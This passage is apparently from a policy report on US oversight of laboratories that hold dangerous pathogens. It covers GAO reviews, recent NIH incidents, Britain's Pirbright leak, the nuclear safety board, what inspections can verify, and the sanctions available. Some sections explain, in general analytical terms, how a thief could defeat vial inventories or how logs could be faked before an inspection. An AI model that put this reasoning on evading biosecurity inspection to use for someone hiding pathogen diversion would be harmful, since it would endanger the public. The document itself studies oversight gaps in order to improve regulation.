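| Reporting line of the APHIS inspectors | 1 | Wrote down in April 2018 that their director reports to the head of APHIS's office and meets it monthly |
| Who leads which inspection | 2 | Adopted a joint procedure in December 2017, with checks before and after each inspection |
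| Risks from the program's place inside the agencies | 2 | Paid for an outside review, finished in March 2019, and acted on a number of its eight recommendations |
| Directing inspections at the greatest risks | 2 | Began to schedule inspections using scores for what an entity holds and its record of compliance |
| Sharing information with laboratories | 2 | Decided to share common breaches, equipment failures and good practice |
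| Staffing and training | 2 | Assessed both agencies' needs together and developed joint courses for inspectors |

The two directors now meet every two weeks to schedule inspections and check that the right agency will lead each one, which should prevent a repeat of the 2015 mistakes. But none of GAO's 11 recommendations was to move the program out of CDC and APHIS. GAO asked the program to assess the risks of being part of those agencies and reduce them as needed, so the program was able to satisfy every recommendation while staying where it was.

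GAO labeled recommendations "implemented" when it accepted that the agencies had taken the steps it asked for, and it relied largely on program documents and what officials said. For instance, a senior official told GAO that an independent board would regularly assess the structural risks. GAO closed that recommendation without waiting to see what such a board would find.

The agencies also narrowed one rule while fixing it. The 2015 amendment assigned CDC to lead inspections of every laboratory that the Agriculture Department owned, but the December 2017 procedure covers only those that APHIS owns. APHIS can therefore lead an inspection of an Agricultural Research Service laboratory, even though both agencies answer to the Secretary of Agriculture, and the November 2015 inspection would no longer break the agreement. The same gap exists on the health side, where it matters more. CDC officials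 told GAO that they saw no conflict in leading inspections of HHS laboratories outside CDC, which include those of its sister agency, NIH.

That gap would close if the two departments, rather than just the two agencies, inspected each other's laboratories, but this would be hard to staff. In 2016 the APHIS part of the program had a budget of about $5.5 million and 38 registered entities, while the CDC part had $21 million and 238 entities. APHIS's small group of specialists in animal and plant disease would have to lead inspections of NIH's Ebola laboratories, and they would probably need CDC's experts to accompany them.

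### NIH's laboratories since 2025

NIH has had serious problems at two sites with BSL-4 laboratories in the past two years. The first was the Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where scientists studied Ebola virus and other dangerous pathogens. At the end of April 2025, NIH stopped all research there in what it called a "safety stand-down." It said that personnel problems among contract staff had compromised the facility's safety culture. The director went on administrative leave. An unnamed official told Fox News that one researcher had made a hole in another's protective equipment, but NIH did not confirm this in its statement.

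The laboratory's owner decided to close it, which shows that an owner can act firmly and fast. It also meant that outsiders had to rely on the owner's explanation. "Personnel problems" could mean anything from poor timekeeping to sabotage, and people who suspected a political motive had no independent findings to consult.

The second site is Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Hamilton, Montana, a town of about 5,000 people. In November 2025 a sedated monkey bit an employee there. Disinformation Chronicle, a newsletter strongly critical of the laboratory, published a whistleblower's claims about the aftermath in *Whistleblower Documents Highlight Serious Safety Concerns for NIH Virus Lab in Montana*. According to the whistleblower, seven months after the bite the laboratory still had no proper procedure for a worker exposed to a BSL-4 pathogen. The documents reportedly show that an exposed worker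 would go to a hospital in Missoula, about an hour away, and that someone would then have to work out where to send them.

These claims are unproven. In a local newspaper report, *Hamilton lab at center of scrutiny*, Dowd (2026) writes that federal health officials have acknowledged at least one recent exposure incident at the laboratory, but that claims of a cover-up remain unverified. *NIH Rocky Mountain Labs*, a follow-up article in the newsletter Disinformation Chronicle, quotes an email from NIH's head of research saying that staff had followed established biosafety protocols. That does not really answer the whistleblower's complaint that the protocols themselves are inadequate. The article also says that a room for field samples had no lock, that NIH fitted one within a day of the newsletter's first article, and that NIH sent its own biosafety experts to inspect the site. If so, NIH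 acted quickly, but it was responding to a journalist, and the inspection was internal.

The criminal case began on 25 January 2026, when customs officers at Detroit's airport stopped two of the laboratory's researchers, Vincent Munster and Claude Kwe. They were returning from the Republic of Congo, which had an outbreak of mpox (formerly called monkeypox). Munster heads the section that studies how viruses pass from animals to people. On 2 June prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy to smuggle the virus into the country and with making false statements. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health*, prosecutors allege that the men said a large case held diagnostic and testing equipment, when it held 113 vials. By the time of the complaint, the FBI had tested 20 of the vials and found deactivated mpox virus in 17, chickenpox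 virus in one and only human DNA in two. ABC News' *Scientists charged with bringing deactivated mpox virus into US, lying to authorities* (2026) adds that the men are accused of having no permits. Neither man has been convicted, and both are presumed innocent.

A dozen scientists interviewed by Houghton for *Montana scientists, others, fear federal campaign against them* thought that any offence was over paperwork and had put nobody at risk. One of them, former senior CDC official Daniel Jernigan, said that inactivated samples carry no risk but that a traveller must have the documents for them. He recalled reprimands for such lapses but no arrests. Houghton also describes the charges as part of a wider political campaign against scientists associated with Anthony Fauci, the former head of the NIH institute that runs the laboratory.

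The scientists are probably right about the danger from those 17 vials, if the FBI's tests are accurate. But the paperwork has a purpose, because live and dead virus look the same in a vial and a customs officer has only the certificate and the traveller's word to go on. Experts can also be mistaken, and the CDC anthrax accident happened because they wrongly believed they had killed the bacteria.

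An internal NIH investigation followed, and an associate director of the laboratory told the county health board in July that both men were suspended and barred from the campus. What happened between January and June is less clear. Bureaucracy Times' *NIH Watchdog Opens Laboratory Vetting Review* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, reports a whistleblower's allegation that Munster and associates could still enter the laboratory after the airport stop, but nobody has publicly established this. Of the allegations, this one matters most for judging NIH as an overseer, because NIH controls who can enter the laboratory. The FBI's background check under the select agent rules would not settle the matter, since it looks for legal bars to access, and being under investigation is different from being charged or convicted.

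Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana wrote to the HHS inspector general on 26 May, a week before the charges. According to Bureaucracy Times, he cited the whistleblower's complaint and two reported incidents of possible exposure to Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus. After the charges, he said in *DOJ Charges Scientists from Rocky Mountain Laboratory with Smuggling Monkeypox* (2026) that the two men had lied to customs officers, though a court has yet to decide whether they did. Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee sent NIH's director 12 questions in their *Letter to Director Bhattacharya* (2026), to be answered by 30 June. They asked, among other things, whether NIH had any earlier warning about either man, when it learned of the airport stop and what it did then.

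On 15 October 2026, the inspector general announced a review of how NIH vets laboratory staff who have access to high-risk pathogens, Bureaucracy Times reports. The review is narrower than the one Sheehy requested, and it may not cover the monkey bite or the plans for treating exposed workers. The inspector general is part of HHS, but the law protects its independence, so it is much more independent of NIH than NIH's own biosafety staff. Its agents also helped investigate the criminal case, but it does not routinely inspect laboratories.

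According to public accounts, none of these problems came to light through a select agent inspection. NIH announced the Fort Detrick closure itself, customs officers opened the case of vials, and a whistleblower described the exposure plans.

GAO, which is independent of HHS and the Agriculture Department, made another recent discovery when it examined their sales of surplus equipment. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*, an article from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, reports that the two departments sold 1,316 pieces of laboratory equipment between 2022 and 2025. Nine were freeze dryers and mass spectrometers subject to export controls. Federal regulations required the departments to tell the agency that manages such sales about the controls, but they had not. GAO then used invented identities, including a fake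 charity, to acquire four items that experts said could pose a biosecurity risk. Neither department had assessed that risk. Both had biosecurity experts, since they run the select agent regulator, but they had concentrated on decontaminating the equipment and apparently hadn't asked who might buy it.

### Britain after the Pirbright leak

Britain had a regulator with a similar conflict of interest until a virus escaped. Foot-and-mouth disease rarely affects people, but it spreads very quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs, and an outbreak in 2001 led to the slaughter of millions of British animals. In August 2007 the disease appeared on a farm in Surrey. The virus was a laboratory strain collected in a 1967 outbreak, and the laboratories using it were a few miles away at Pirbright.

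Two organisations worked with the strain on that site: the Institute for Animal Health, a public research body, and Merial, a private vaccine maker that grew the virus in far larger quantities. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, led the official investigation, and Professor Brian Spratt of Imperial College London carried out an independent review. Both thought that live virus from Merial's production had most likely entered the site's old, leaky drains in waste water and escaped into the soil during heavy rain. Building vehicles then probably carried contaminated mud out of the gates and past the first farm, though nobody could prove each step. The disease reached eight farms before the authorities eradicated it.

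The institute owned the drains, and the people responsible for the site had discussed replacing them for several years without agreeing who should pay. The environment and farming ministry, Defra, licensed and inspected both organisations' work with the virus. It was also a major customer of the institute and paid for much of its research. If Defra's inspectors had insisted on new drains, Defra might have had to pay part of the bill.

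This conflict did not necessarily cause the leak. The virus probably came from the private company's production, and an independent inspector could also have failed to look underground. But a regulator with money at stake in a repair has a reason to delay it, and this repair had been delayed for years.

Sir Bill Callaghan, a former chair of the Health and Safety Commission, then reviewed the rules for animal pathogens. In December 2007 he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive take over inspection and enforcement from Defra, which it did in 2008. Defra could still commission research at Pirbright but no longer had to decide whether the research was safe. The change also gave Britain one inspectorate in place of several, because the executive already regulated laboratories that handled human pathogens and genetically modified organisms.

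The British government separated the two roles within months of the accident. The American government has known about a similar problem since at least 2002, when GAO reported on it, and has responded with changes inside the agencies. One possible reason for the difference is that Britain already had a body suited to the work. The nearest American equivalent, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, covers only workers' safety, so Congress would probably have to create a new body.

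### Nuclear weapons laboratories

The U.S. Energy Department owns the laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, such as Los Alamos in New Mexico, and both writes and enforces their nuclear safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, generally has no authority over them. In 1988, after revelations about safety problems and contamination at weapons plants, Congress created an outside adviser, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

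The board is separate from the Energy Department and employs its own engineers, some of them stationed permanently at the sites. It can hold hearings and require the department to give it information. It can also send formal recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them, but it cannot fine anyone or order a building to close. In GAO's terms, the board has independence and expertise but no enforcement authority.

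A public recommendation can still have considerable force, because a secretary who ignored one and then had an accident would face hard questions from Congress. In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people outside the site to radiation far above the department's guideline. The department accepted the recommendation and spent years strengthening the building and its safety systems.

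The board's weaknesses are its access to information and its membership. In 2018 the Energy Department, which the board oversees, issued an order restricting what the board's staff could see and whom they could speak to. The board objected that the order conflicted with its legal powers. Congress strengthened the board's right of access in a law passed at the end of 2019, and the department rewrote the order in the board's favour in 2020, after a two-year dispute.

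The president also has to nominate the members, and the Senate has to confirm them. The board has five seats and normally needs three members for a quorum. Departures in 2025 left it with fewer than three. Its engineers could still visit sites and write reports, but board members must approve any recommendation to a cabinet secretary. A government that found the board a nuisance could therefore block its recommendations by leaving seats empty, without abolishing it.

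### The case for in-house regulation

One legitimate reason to keep a regulator close to the laboratories is expertise. Few people understand BSL-4 work, and many of them work at CDC or NIH. Senior program officials told GAO that it helps inspectors when they can ask CDC and APHIS scientists about unfamiliar techniques or equipment, and that CDC scientists had helped write the program's guidance. Many laboratory representatives and some of GAO's experts agreed.

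But inspectors can ask scientists for advice without sharing a boss with them. A regulator can also employ specialist inspectors, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive does. The program's officials said they tried to limit their reliance on scientists elsewhere in the two agencies because it might raise concerns about conflicts of interest, so the program does not get the full benefit of being in-house. And expertise did not prevent the 2014 accident, which happened in a laboratory full of anthrax specialists.

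Outsiders can inspect secret government work if the law gives them the right. Some work on pathogens is classified because it concerns defence against biological weapons, and an outside inspector might not be allowed in. The nuclear board has dealt with this problem for decades, and its staff hold security clearances. The dispute over the 2018 order suggests that the law has to state inspectors' right of access explicitly, because an agency that controls the secrets can find reasons to keep them out.

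Speed is the best of the three arguments. In 2015, a military laboratory turned out to have been shipping live anthrax. CDC officials said their half of the program could switch quickly to incident response because it sits in an office that deals with emergencies. NIH stopped work at Fort Detrick without having to persuade another agency first. An outside regulator may need to gather evidence that would survive a legal challenge.

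An owner doesn't have to be the regulator to act quickly, though. Any laboratory's owner can stop work whenever it likes, and NIH could still have closed the Fort Detrick facility if a completely separate agency had inspected it. Independent inspection matters most when the owner doesn't want to act. If the allegation about Rocky Mountain Laboratories is true, NIH let researchers back into a BSL-4 site after customs officers had stopped them with undeclared vials. The select agent regulator was another agency in the same department as NIH.

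## What can an inspector verify, and what escapes inspection?

Even an inspector who is independent of a laboratory's owner can rely only on what is in the rooms that day, what staff say and what the records contain. The inspector can find a faulty air filter this way, but not an accident last spring that nobody recorded. Inspections can therefore verify compliance with some rules better than others.

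### How a select agent inspection works

The Federal Select Agent Program divides its inspections into six types. Some of the 196 visits in 2024 had more than one purpose, and the table counts each visit under its main purpose.

| Type | What inspectors review | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The parts of a registration most likely to have problems, and often the laboratory's response to earlier findings | 141 |
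| Renewal | Every registered laboratory and all the documents, before the program renews the certificate | 24 |
| Amendment assessment | A proposed change, such as a new room | 15 |
| Maximum containment | BSL-4 laboratories and their documents | 9 |
| New entity | An applicant's premises and paperwork | 5 |
| Compliance | The registration, with a focus on compliance problems | 2 |

Only the renewal inspection covers everything an established entity does. The number of renewals rises and falls over the years. There were 83 in 2023 but 24 in 2024, so most inspections in 2024 covered selected parts of an entity's work.

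How often inspectors visit depends on the entity. CDC schedules inspections using scores that partly reflect an entity's size and whether it uses animals, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's briefing for laboratories. Between renewals, an entity that scores 100 or more can expect a visit every year, and one that scores below 100 can expect a single visit, which will probably be remote if it holds no select agents or only stores them. APHIS visits its own entities every year, and BSL-4 laboratories also have annual inspections.

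The program may propose dates for an announced inspection up to six months ahead. The lead inspector then agrees with the laboratory on which documents to review and whom to interview. For an unannounced inspection, the inspector contacts the laboratory on the day of the inspection or the day before. A laboratory could tidy its benches in that time, but it probably couldn't fabricate three years of training records. The program now announces all renewal inspections, which are the most thorough, so laboratories have the most time to prepare for them.

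On site, the team goes through the registered laboratories and storage areas. *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018), from the HHS inspector general's office (HHS OIG), describes these visits. Inspectors may watch people work and interview them, and they read the laboratory's training records and its safety, security and emergency plans. They use checklists that restate each rule as an item to mark yes, no or not applicable. The program publishes many of these checklists and encourages laboratories to practise with them.

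Before leaving, the inspectors brief the managers on what they found. The Federal Select Agent Program aims to send a written report within 30 business days, or within 10 if a finding needs urgent action. In 2025 it issued 164 final reports, 88% of them on time, and made two urgent findings. A lapse in government funding that autumn delayed 19 of the 20 late reports. The program had met the deadline every time in the previous three years.

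Seven of the 164 reports covered inspections from 2024, and reports on 12 inspections from December 2025 were still pending. That implies about 169 inspections in 2025, down from 196. The 88% figure measures only how quickly the program wrote its reports, not whether inspectors missed problems.

The laboratory must then correct each fault and upload documents to prove it. A finding stays open until the program accepts the response, though the program can "conditionally close" a finding that the laboratory has not fully addressed if the program wants no further action for now. Inspectors may check the correction on a later visit, but until then the program relies on documents that the laboratory chose.

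### What inspectors find, and whether surprise helps

Inspectors nearly always find possible breaches of the rules. HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017) examined CDC's 500 inspections of 275 entities between 2013 and 2015. CDC recorded at least two possible breaches at every entity, with a median of 22.

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*, inspectors recorded about 3,450 departures from the rules between 2019 and 2023. They rated 75% as low severity, a category that includes inadequate signs and missed annual reviews of plans. They rated 164 as serious, meaning the departure posed an immediate threat or showed a need for systemic improvement. About 44% of all departures concerned biosafety.

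The best published evidence on unannounced inspections is Bjork and Sosin (2017), *Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections*, which the program lists among its own publications. The study analysed 2,267 biosafety and security findings from 296 CDC-led inspections in 2014 and 2015. In unannounced inspections, 21% of the biosafety findings were in the higher risk levels, compared with 12% in announced inspections. For security findings, the figures were 18% and 7%. Bjork and Sosin suggested that more unannounced inspections might be beneficial.

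That conclusion is plausible, but CDC did not choose laboratories for unannounced inspections at random. If it chose those it already had doubts about, inspectors would have found worse problems there even with notice. The inspector general's figures are also mixed. Unannounced renewal inspections had a median of 22 findings, compared with 13 for announced ones, but there were only 11 unannounced ones. Verification inspections showed the reverse, with nine findings on unannounced visits and 14 on announced ones.

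The pandemic provides another rough comparison of announced and unannounced inspections. In 2022, only four of the program's 198 inspections were unannounced, and it recorded 12 serious departures. In 2023, 81 of 198 were unannounced, and it recorded 28. But the program also did far more verification inspections in 2023, which concentrate on the riskiest areas, so surprise may explain only part of the increase. In the first seven months of 2024, 62% of inspections were unannounced.

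Trends in the number of findings need similar care. According to the program's presentation, the average number per inspection fell from 4.2 in 2019 to 3.1 in 2023. But the presentation's yearly totals for 2023, 771 findings from 198 inspections, give an average of 3.9.

### Which rules an inspector can check

Some rules leave evidence that an inspector can see at any time, while others concern events that are over in seconds.

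| What the rule concerns | How an inspector can check it | What the inspector can miss | How checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and equipment | Observe the airflow, read test certificates | A fault that came and went between visits | Easy |
| Plans, approvals and training | Read the documents | Whether anyone follows them | Easy |
| Inventory | Compare the list with the freezer | Unlisted vials, wrong contents, a stolen trace | Partly |
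| Daily conduct | Watch and interview staff | What people do when nobody is watching | Hard |
| Unreported accidents | Interview staff, compare medical and repair records | An accident that left no record | Hard |
| Undeclared work | Follow up tips and stray samples | Almost all of it | Nearly impossible |

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* gives examples for each rule. If a BSL-3 laboratory lacks inward airflow, or its exhaust filters have failed a required test, the program can order the affected work to stop immediately. Inspectors can check these rules well because two competent people would usually reach the same answer, and the laboratory cannot easily dispute it.

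Inspectors can also miss failures to follow the procedure for putting on and taking off protective equipment. People tend to take more care when an inspector is watching, so one correct demonstration shows that they know the procedure but gives little idea of whether they follow it at the end of a long shift.

These differences also affect the statistics. In Bjork and Sosin's study, equipment and facilities made up the largest share of biosafety findings, at 28%. Such problems may really be the most common, or they may just be easier to see than bad habits.

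To cover the time between visits, the rules require each entity to inspect itself at least once a year. Of the 21 entities HHS OIG surveyed, 18 said they had inspected all the required areas in each year from 2013 to 2015. But 15 of the 24 CDC inspectors surveyed said that such internal inspections were not always thorough enough. The sample was not random, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. CDC can also learn only so much from an internal inspection, because its inspectors see mainly the resulting paperwork.

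Undeclared work is the hardest to check. Inspectors have the right to enter any site where an entity works with select agents, but they have to know the site exists. They could notice an unexplained sample or a publication that describes an experiment missing from the registration. Otherwise they depend on someone reporting the work. The two departments' inspectors general run confidential reporting systems for this purpose, which have received no more than five reports a year since 2015.

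### Why counting vials is weaker than weighing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors can check whether a plant's plutonium is all accounted for. They take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure. If the shortfall is larger than the likely measurement error, the plant has to explain it. This works fairly well because plutonium does not multiply in storage and a bomb needs kilograms of it.

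An inventory can account for containers, but it cannot establish how much of a pathogen exists or who has some, because pathogens can be grown from a trace. If a single bacterium divides once an hour and has enough nutrients, it will have more than 16 million descendants after a day. Somebody could take a speck from a vial, put the vial back and grow as much as they wanted elsewhere, and the vial count would still be correct. A laboratory could also accidentally lose a vial and be no less able to grow the organism.

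Measuring a stock of toxin is more informative than measuring a stock of a living pathogen, because toxins do not reproduce and the rules on them apply only above set quantities. But a laboratory that has the bacteria that make botulinum toxin can produce more of it.

Inventories are still useful, because a thief may take the whole vial. Suppose a laboratory lists 10,000 vials and 10 of them are missing. An inspector picks 300 entries at random and looks for each vial in the freezer. Assume that the inspector always notices when a vial is missing and that nobody has put a substitute in its place.

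Each missing vial has a 3% chance of being among the 300 checked and a 97% chance of being left out. The chance that all 10 are left out is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so the inspector has only about a 26% chance of finding at least one gap. To raise that to 95%, the inspector would have to check about 2,600 vials. At one minute each, that would take about 43 hours, and the vials would have to stay frozen throughout.

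The same 300 checks are much more likely to detect a larger loss. If 100 vials were missing, the checks would reveal at least one about 95% of the time. Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to detect a badly kept inventory, but they are likely to miss a careful thief who takes only a few vials.

An inspector who picks vials from the inventory list and looks for them in the freezer cannot find a vial that was never listed. Choosing vials from the freezer and looking for them on the list partly fixes this. It can catch an unlisted vial in that freezer, but not one in a freezer that nobody mentioned. Neither check establishes what is inside a vial unless someone tests it.

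### The case for keeping records

Suppose a laboratory breaks a rule for 30 days and leaves no record, perhaps by disposing of waste without sterilising it while a machine is broken. An inspector visits on one random day in three years and would certainly recognise the problem if it were happening. The chance that the visit falls during the lapse is 30 in 1,095 days, or about 3%.

More frequent visits help only modestly. One random visit a year raises the chance of detecting the problem to about 8%. The chance is close to zero if the laboratory knows about the problem and learns the date of the visit months ahead.

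If the machine keeps a reliable log of every cycle, however, the inspector can see the 30-day gap whenever the visit takes place. The main argument for documentation is that it lets a visit of a few days cover the whole period since the last one. According to *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*, select agent laboratories must keep their records for three years, which is also the longest normal gap between renewals.

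The argument fails if the log is false. Someone who skipped a daily check can fill in a month of ticks on the morning of the inspection. Automatic records are harder to fake than handwritten ones, and an inspector can compare records that different people keep. For example, if a technician signed for a check on a day when the door system shows no entry, the discrepancy needs explaining. But comparing records takes time, and an inspector with a yes-or-no checklist can easily confirm that a log exists and move on.

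A log can also be honest and still mislead, if the people who kept it were wrong about what they were recording.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

That kind of error is a serious risk with inactivation, the process of killing a pathogen so that others can study it safely. The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah was supposed to send out anthrax spores killed with radiation, but over 12 years it sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories. The live shipments were discovered in May 2015, after a private laboratory in Maryland grew bacteria from its sample.

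The 3% problem doesn't explain why the failure at Dugway lasted so long. The laboratory's method for killing spores was unreliable for years, so an inspector arriving at almost any time had a chance to catch the problem. On a three-year cycle, the laboratory would have been due about four renewal inspections in that period. However, as in CDC's 2014 accident, staff could truthfully record that a test had found no growth when the spores were still alive, so someone would have had to take a sample and try to grow it to find out.

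The Defense Department's inspector general had begun reviewing the department's select agent laboratories six months before the incident became public. According to *DoD Biosafety Failures* (2016), an account in the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report, the review found four areas of deficiency, including the department's own management of biosafety and biosecurity.

Other laboratories had the same problem as Dugway. In 2016, GAO looked for cases in which laboratories had failed to inactivate a pathogen completely. The select agent regulator knew of 10 between 2003 and 2015. GAO found another 11 and said the true total was unknown. One reason was that the regulator's incident form did not require laboratories to say whether incomplete inactivation was involved, so the regulator could not easily pick out these cases from its information on accidents.

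GAO also found that laboratories had different ideas of what counted as a validated method, partly because federal guidance was limited. In January 2017 APHIS (2017) published a rule that added inactivation provisions to the select agent regulations, and the program now treats failure to follow a validated method as a serious departure. Inspectors can therefore check whether a laboratory followed its method, but it is harder for them to judge whether the method works every time on that organism at that concentration.

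### Forgotten samples

The smallpox vials found at NIH in 2014 had escaped inspection for a different reason. They dated from the 1950s, and staff found them only because the laboratory storing them was preparing to move. CDC later grew live virus from two of them. An international agreement allows only two laboratories to hold smallpox virus, one at CDC in Atlanta and one in Russia.

An inventory check would not have found these smallpox vials, because no inventory listed them. The storage room was not a registered space for smallpox, so select agent inspectors had no reason to open its boxes. People nearby knew how dangerous smallpox was, but they did not notice the vials either.

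APHIS says in its 2024 proposal to revise the rules, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication*, that the select agent program has received at least 100 reports since 2003 from entities that discovered a select agent they were not registered to hold. Many of the samples came from studies by people who had since left, and nobody had taken over responsibility for them. Some were labeled with obsolete names, and others were in laboratories that had stopped using them decades before the regulations existed.

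Registered entities are supposed to reduce this risk by auditing a senior scientist's whole inventory when that person leaves. An institution that has never registered has no select agent inventory to audit. Such an institution is already in violation by holding a sample, so someone who finds one in an old box may be tempted to destroy it and say nothing. The figure of 100 is therefore a minimum, and there is no good way to estimate how many samples remain.

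APHIS proposed to write the duty to report such discoveries into the regulations and to create a separate form for them. Laboratories had often reported them on the form for thefts, losses and releases, which made them harder to analyse. A separate form would help with analysing reported discoveries but would not help anyone find more samples.

### What laboratories reported about themselves in 2024

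Much of what the regulator knows about accidents comes from the laboratories themselves, which must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. A loss means the laboratory cannot account for an agent. A release includes any exposure of a worker and any escape beyond the main barriers around the agent, so a needlestick or a spill outside a safety cabinet can count.

| Reports in 2024 | Number | Outcome |
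|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 0 | |
| Losses | 9 | One item recovered; eight cases put down to record-keeping |
| Releases at registered entities | 83 | 69 people received medical checks or treatment |
| Releases at unregistered laboratories | 190 | 876 people received medical checks or treatment |

Some of the record-keeping errors occurred when staff used or destroyed material without updating the inventory. This explanation is plausible, but an unrecorded disposal leaves the same gap in the inventory as a theft. Unless another record shows what happened, the explanation rests on staff memory and the lack of any sign of theft. The program reported all nine losses to the FBI rather than relying only on the laboratories' accounts.

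Unregistered laboratories accounted for about 70% of the release reports and 93% of the people who received medical attention. The main reason is probably the kind of work they do. A hospital technician may handle a patient's sample on an open bench, with several colleagues nearby, before anyone knows that it contains a select agent. Staff at registered laboratories generally know what they are handling and work behind barriers.

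The figures show that a good deal of exposure to select agents happens in places the Federal Select Agent Program does not routinely inspect. They do not show that unregistered laboratories are more careless, because that would require a rate, such as releases per thousand dangerous samples, which the program does not publish. The program says that none of the 273 releases caused illness or led to spread outside a laboratory.

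A low count of reported incidents is even harder to interpret than a high one. HHS OIG found that 73% of entities reported no theft, loss or release between 2013 and 2015, while one reported 56. Some of those with no reports may have had nothing to report, especially if they only kept toxins in a freezer. But CDC officials worried that entities with no reports for several years might be failing to report incidents, and might be a greater risk than those that did report them. If so, a laboratory that starts to report more accidents may be getting safer, or at least reporting more honestly.

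The program's annual report for 2024 is less cautious, concluding that most registered entities comply with the regulations, "as evidenced by the small number of compliance issues identified". This is decent evidence of compliance with the rules on filters, locks and training certificates, where an inspector would probably have noticed a breach, but weak evidence that unreported accidents are rare, because inspectors would have found few of them even if they were common.

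## What happens to a laboratory that breaks the rules, and what is the public told?

When inspectors record a breach, the laboratory usually just has to fix it. The Federal Select Agent Program can also stop the work or refer the laboratory for a fine or prosecution, but it rarely does. Even then, the public may never learn which laboratory was involved, because federal law keeps most information about individual sites secret.

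### The sanctions, from mildest to most severe

A laboratory normally has 30 days from receiving its inspection report to correct every fault. If the problems are too widespread to fix in that time, the Federal Select Agent Program may offer it a corrective action plan, with a longer timetable and regular progress reports. The plan is voluntary, but a laboratory that refuses it and misses the 30-day deadline risks losing its registration.

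The program can stop work in two ways. An immediate action order stops one activity, room or scientist's project, for example while a waste steriliser is broken. A suspension stops all select agent work at an institution, but the institution may keep its organisms in secure storage. The program suspends a registration when a breach poses an imminent danger, and it refers every suspension to an outside agency for investigation. It can revoke the registration of an institution that is unwilling or unable to comply.

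The program cannot fine anyone itself. Its CDC half refers cases to the HHS inspector general, and its APHIS half refers them to an investigative branch of APHIS. The maximum fine in health cases is $435,272 for an individual and $870,549 for an institution, according to *Penalty adjustment and table* in eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. The Agriculture Department's limits are a dollar higher, according to eCFR's *Adjusted civil monetary penalties*. These are still the 2025 figures because the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cancelled the 2026 increase after a lapse in government funding left it without the inflation data it needed, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

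Either half of the program can also refer a suspected crime to the FBI. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration carries up to five years in prison.

Funders have their own sanctions. NIH can suspend or end grants to an institution that violates the NIH Guidelines. The May 2025 executive order told agencies to write harsher terms into their grants. Under those terms, an institution that breaks the rules on dangerous gain-of-function research could lose its current funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences grants for up to five years.

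Not all of these sanctions work against a laboratory that the government owns.

| Sanction | Can it apply to a federal laboratory? |
|---|---|
| Correction within 30 days | Yes |
| Corrective action plan | Yes |
| Immediate action order or suspension | Yes |
| Revocation of registration | Yes |
| Civil penalty | Unclear |
| Criminal prosecution | Only of individual staff |
| Loss of grants | Little effect, because its agency funds it directly |

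The law's wording leaves it unclear whether a government laboratory can be fined. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the statute behind the health side of the program, makes "any person" who violates the regulations liable to a fine. Elsewhere it mentions a federal agency "that is a registered person", so "any person" might include a government laboratory. But courts usually require very clear wording from Congress before making a federal agency pay a penalty. Such a fine would also only move money between federal accounts.

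The program refers federal laboratories to another inspector general. For an Army laboratory, that would naturally be the Defense Department's inspector general, who is independent of the laboratory but is part of the department that owns it.

### The record for 2024, and two ways to read it

In 2024, one institution started a corrective action plan, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one institution to APHIS investigators for breaking the rules on inventories and records, and none to the HHS inspector general. It has made between zero and seven such referrals a year since 2015.

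It also notified the FBI of 14 security matters. Nine were the losses already described, and the others included a suspected phishing email and a trespasser who never reached a registered area. Notifying the FBI is therefore often a precaution and does not mean that anyone is suspected of a crime.

On a favourable reading, registered laboratories mostly comply and quickly fix their mistakes. The program says that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died because of select agent work in a regulated laboratory, and no illnesses have been reported among the general public. That is a good record, but it covers only regulated work. In 2009 a University of Chicago scientist died of plague after working with a weakened strain that was exempt from the rules.

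The less favourable reading is that inspectors miss the worst breaches, or that the program is reluctant to punish the ones they find. Even seven referrals every year from 2019 to 2023 would total 35, about one for every five of the 164 serious departures in that period. Not every serious departure deserves a fine, and several may come from one laboratory, but the published totals don't show what happened after the departures that weren't referred.

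The program could help settle the question by publishing, without naming laboratories, what action followed each serious departure, how long the correction took and whether the problem came back. If laboratories nearly always fixed these problems promptly and permanently, the low number of referrals would be reassuring.

Inspectors do not find every breach. One way to estimate how many they miss is to send a second team to the same laboratories without showing it the first team's findings. Suppose the first team finds 20 breaches, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of all breaches. The true total would be about 30, including five that both teams missed. This is probably an underestimate, since both teams would tend to miss the same well-hidden breaches. The program does not appear to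 have published anything of this kind.

### Texas A&M University, 2006–2008

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University helped clean a chamber in which colleagues had exposed mice to airborne *Brucella*, bacteria that can cause a long, feverish illness in people. She became infected and was ill for weeks before doctors identified the cause. The university was legally required to tell the CDC immediately, but it did not.

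The university finally reported the infection in April 2007, after Edward Hammond, who ran a small watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, requested its records under Texas law. In June Hammond published documents about three more workers, whose blood tests suggested exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university had not reported those cases either. At the end of that month CDC ordered it to stop all select agent work.

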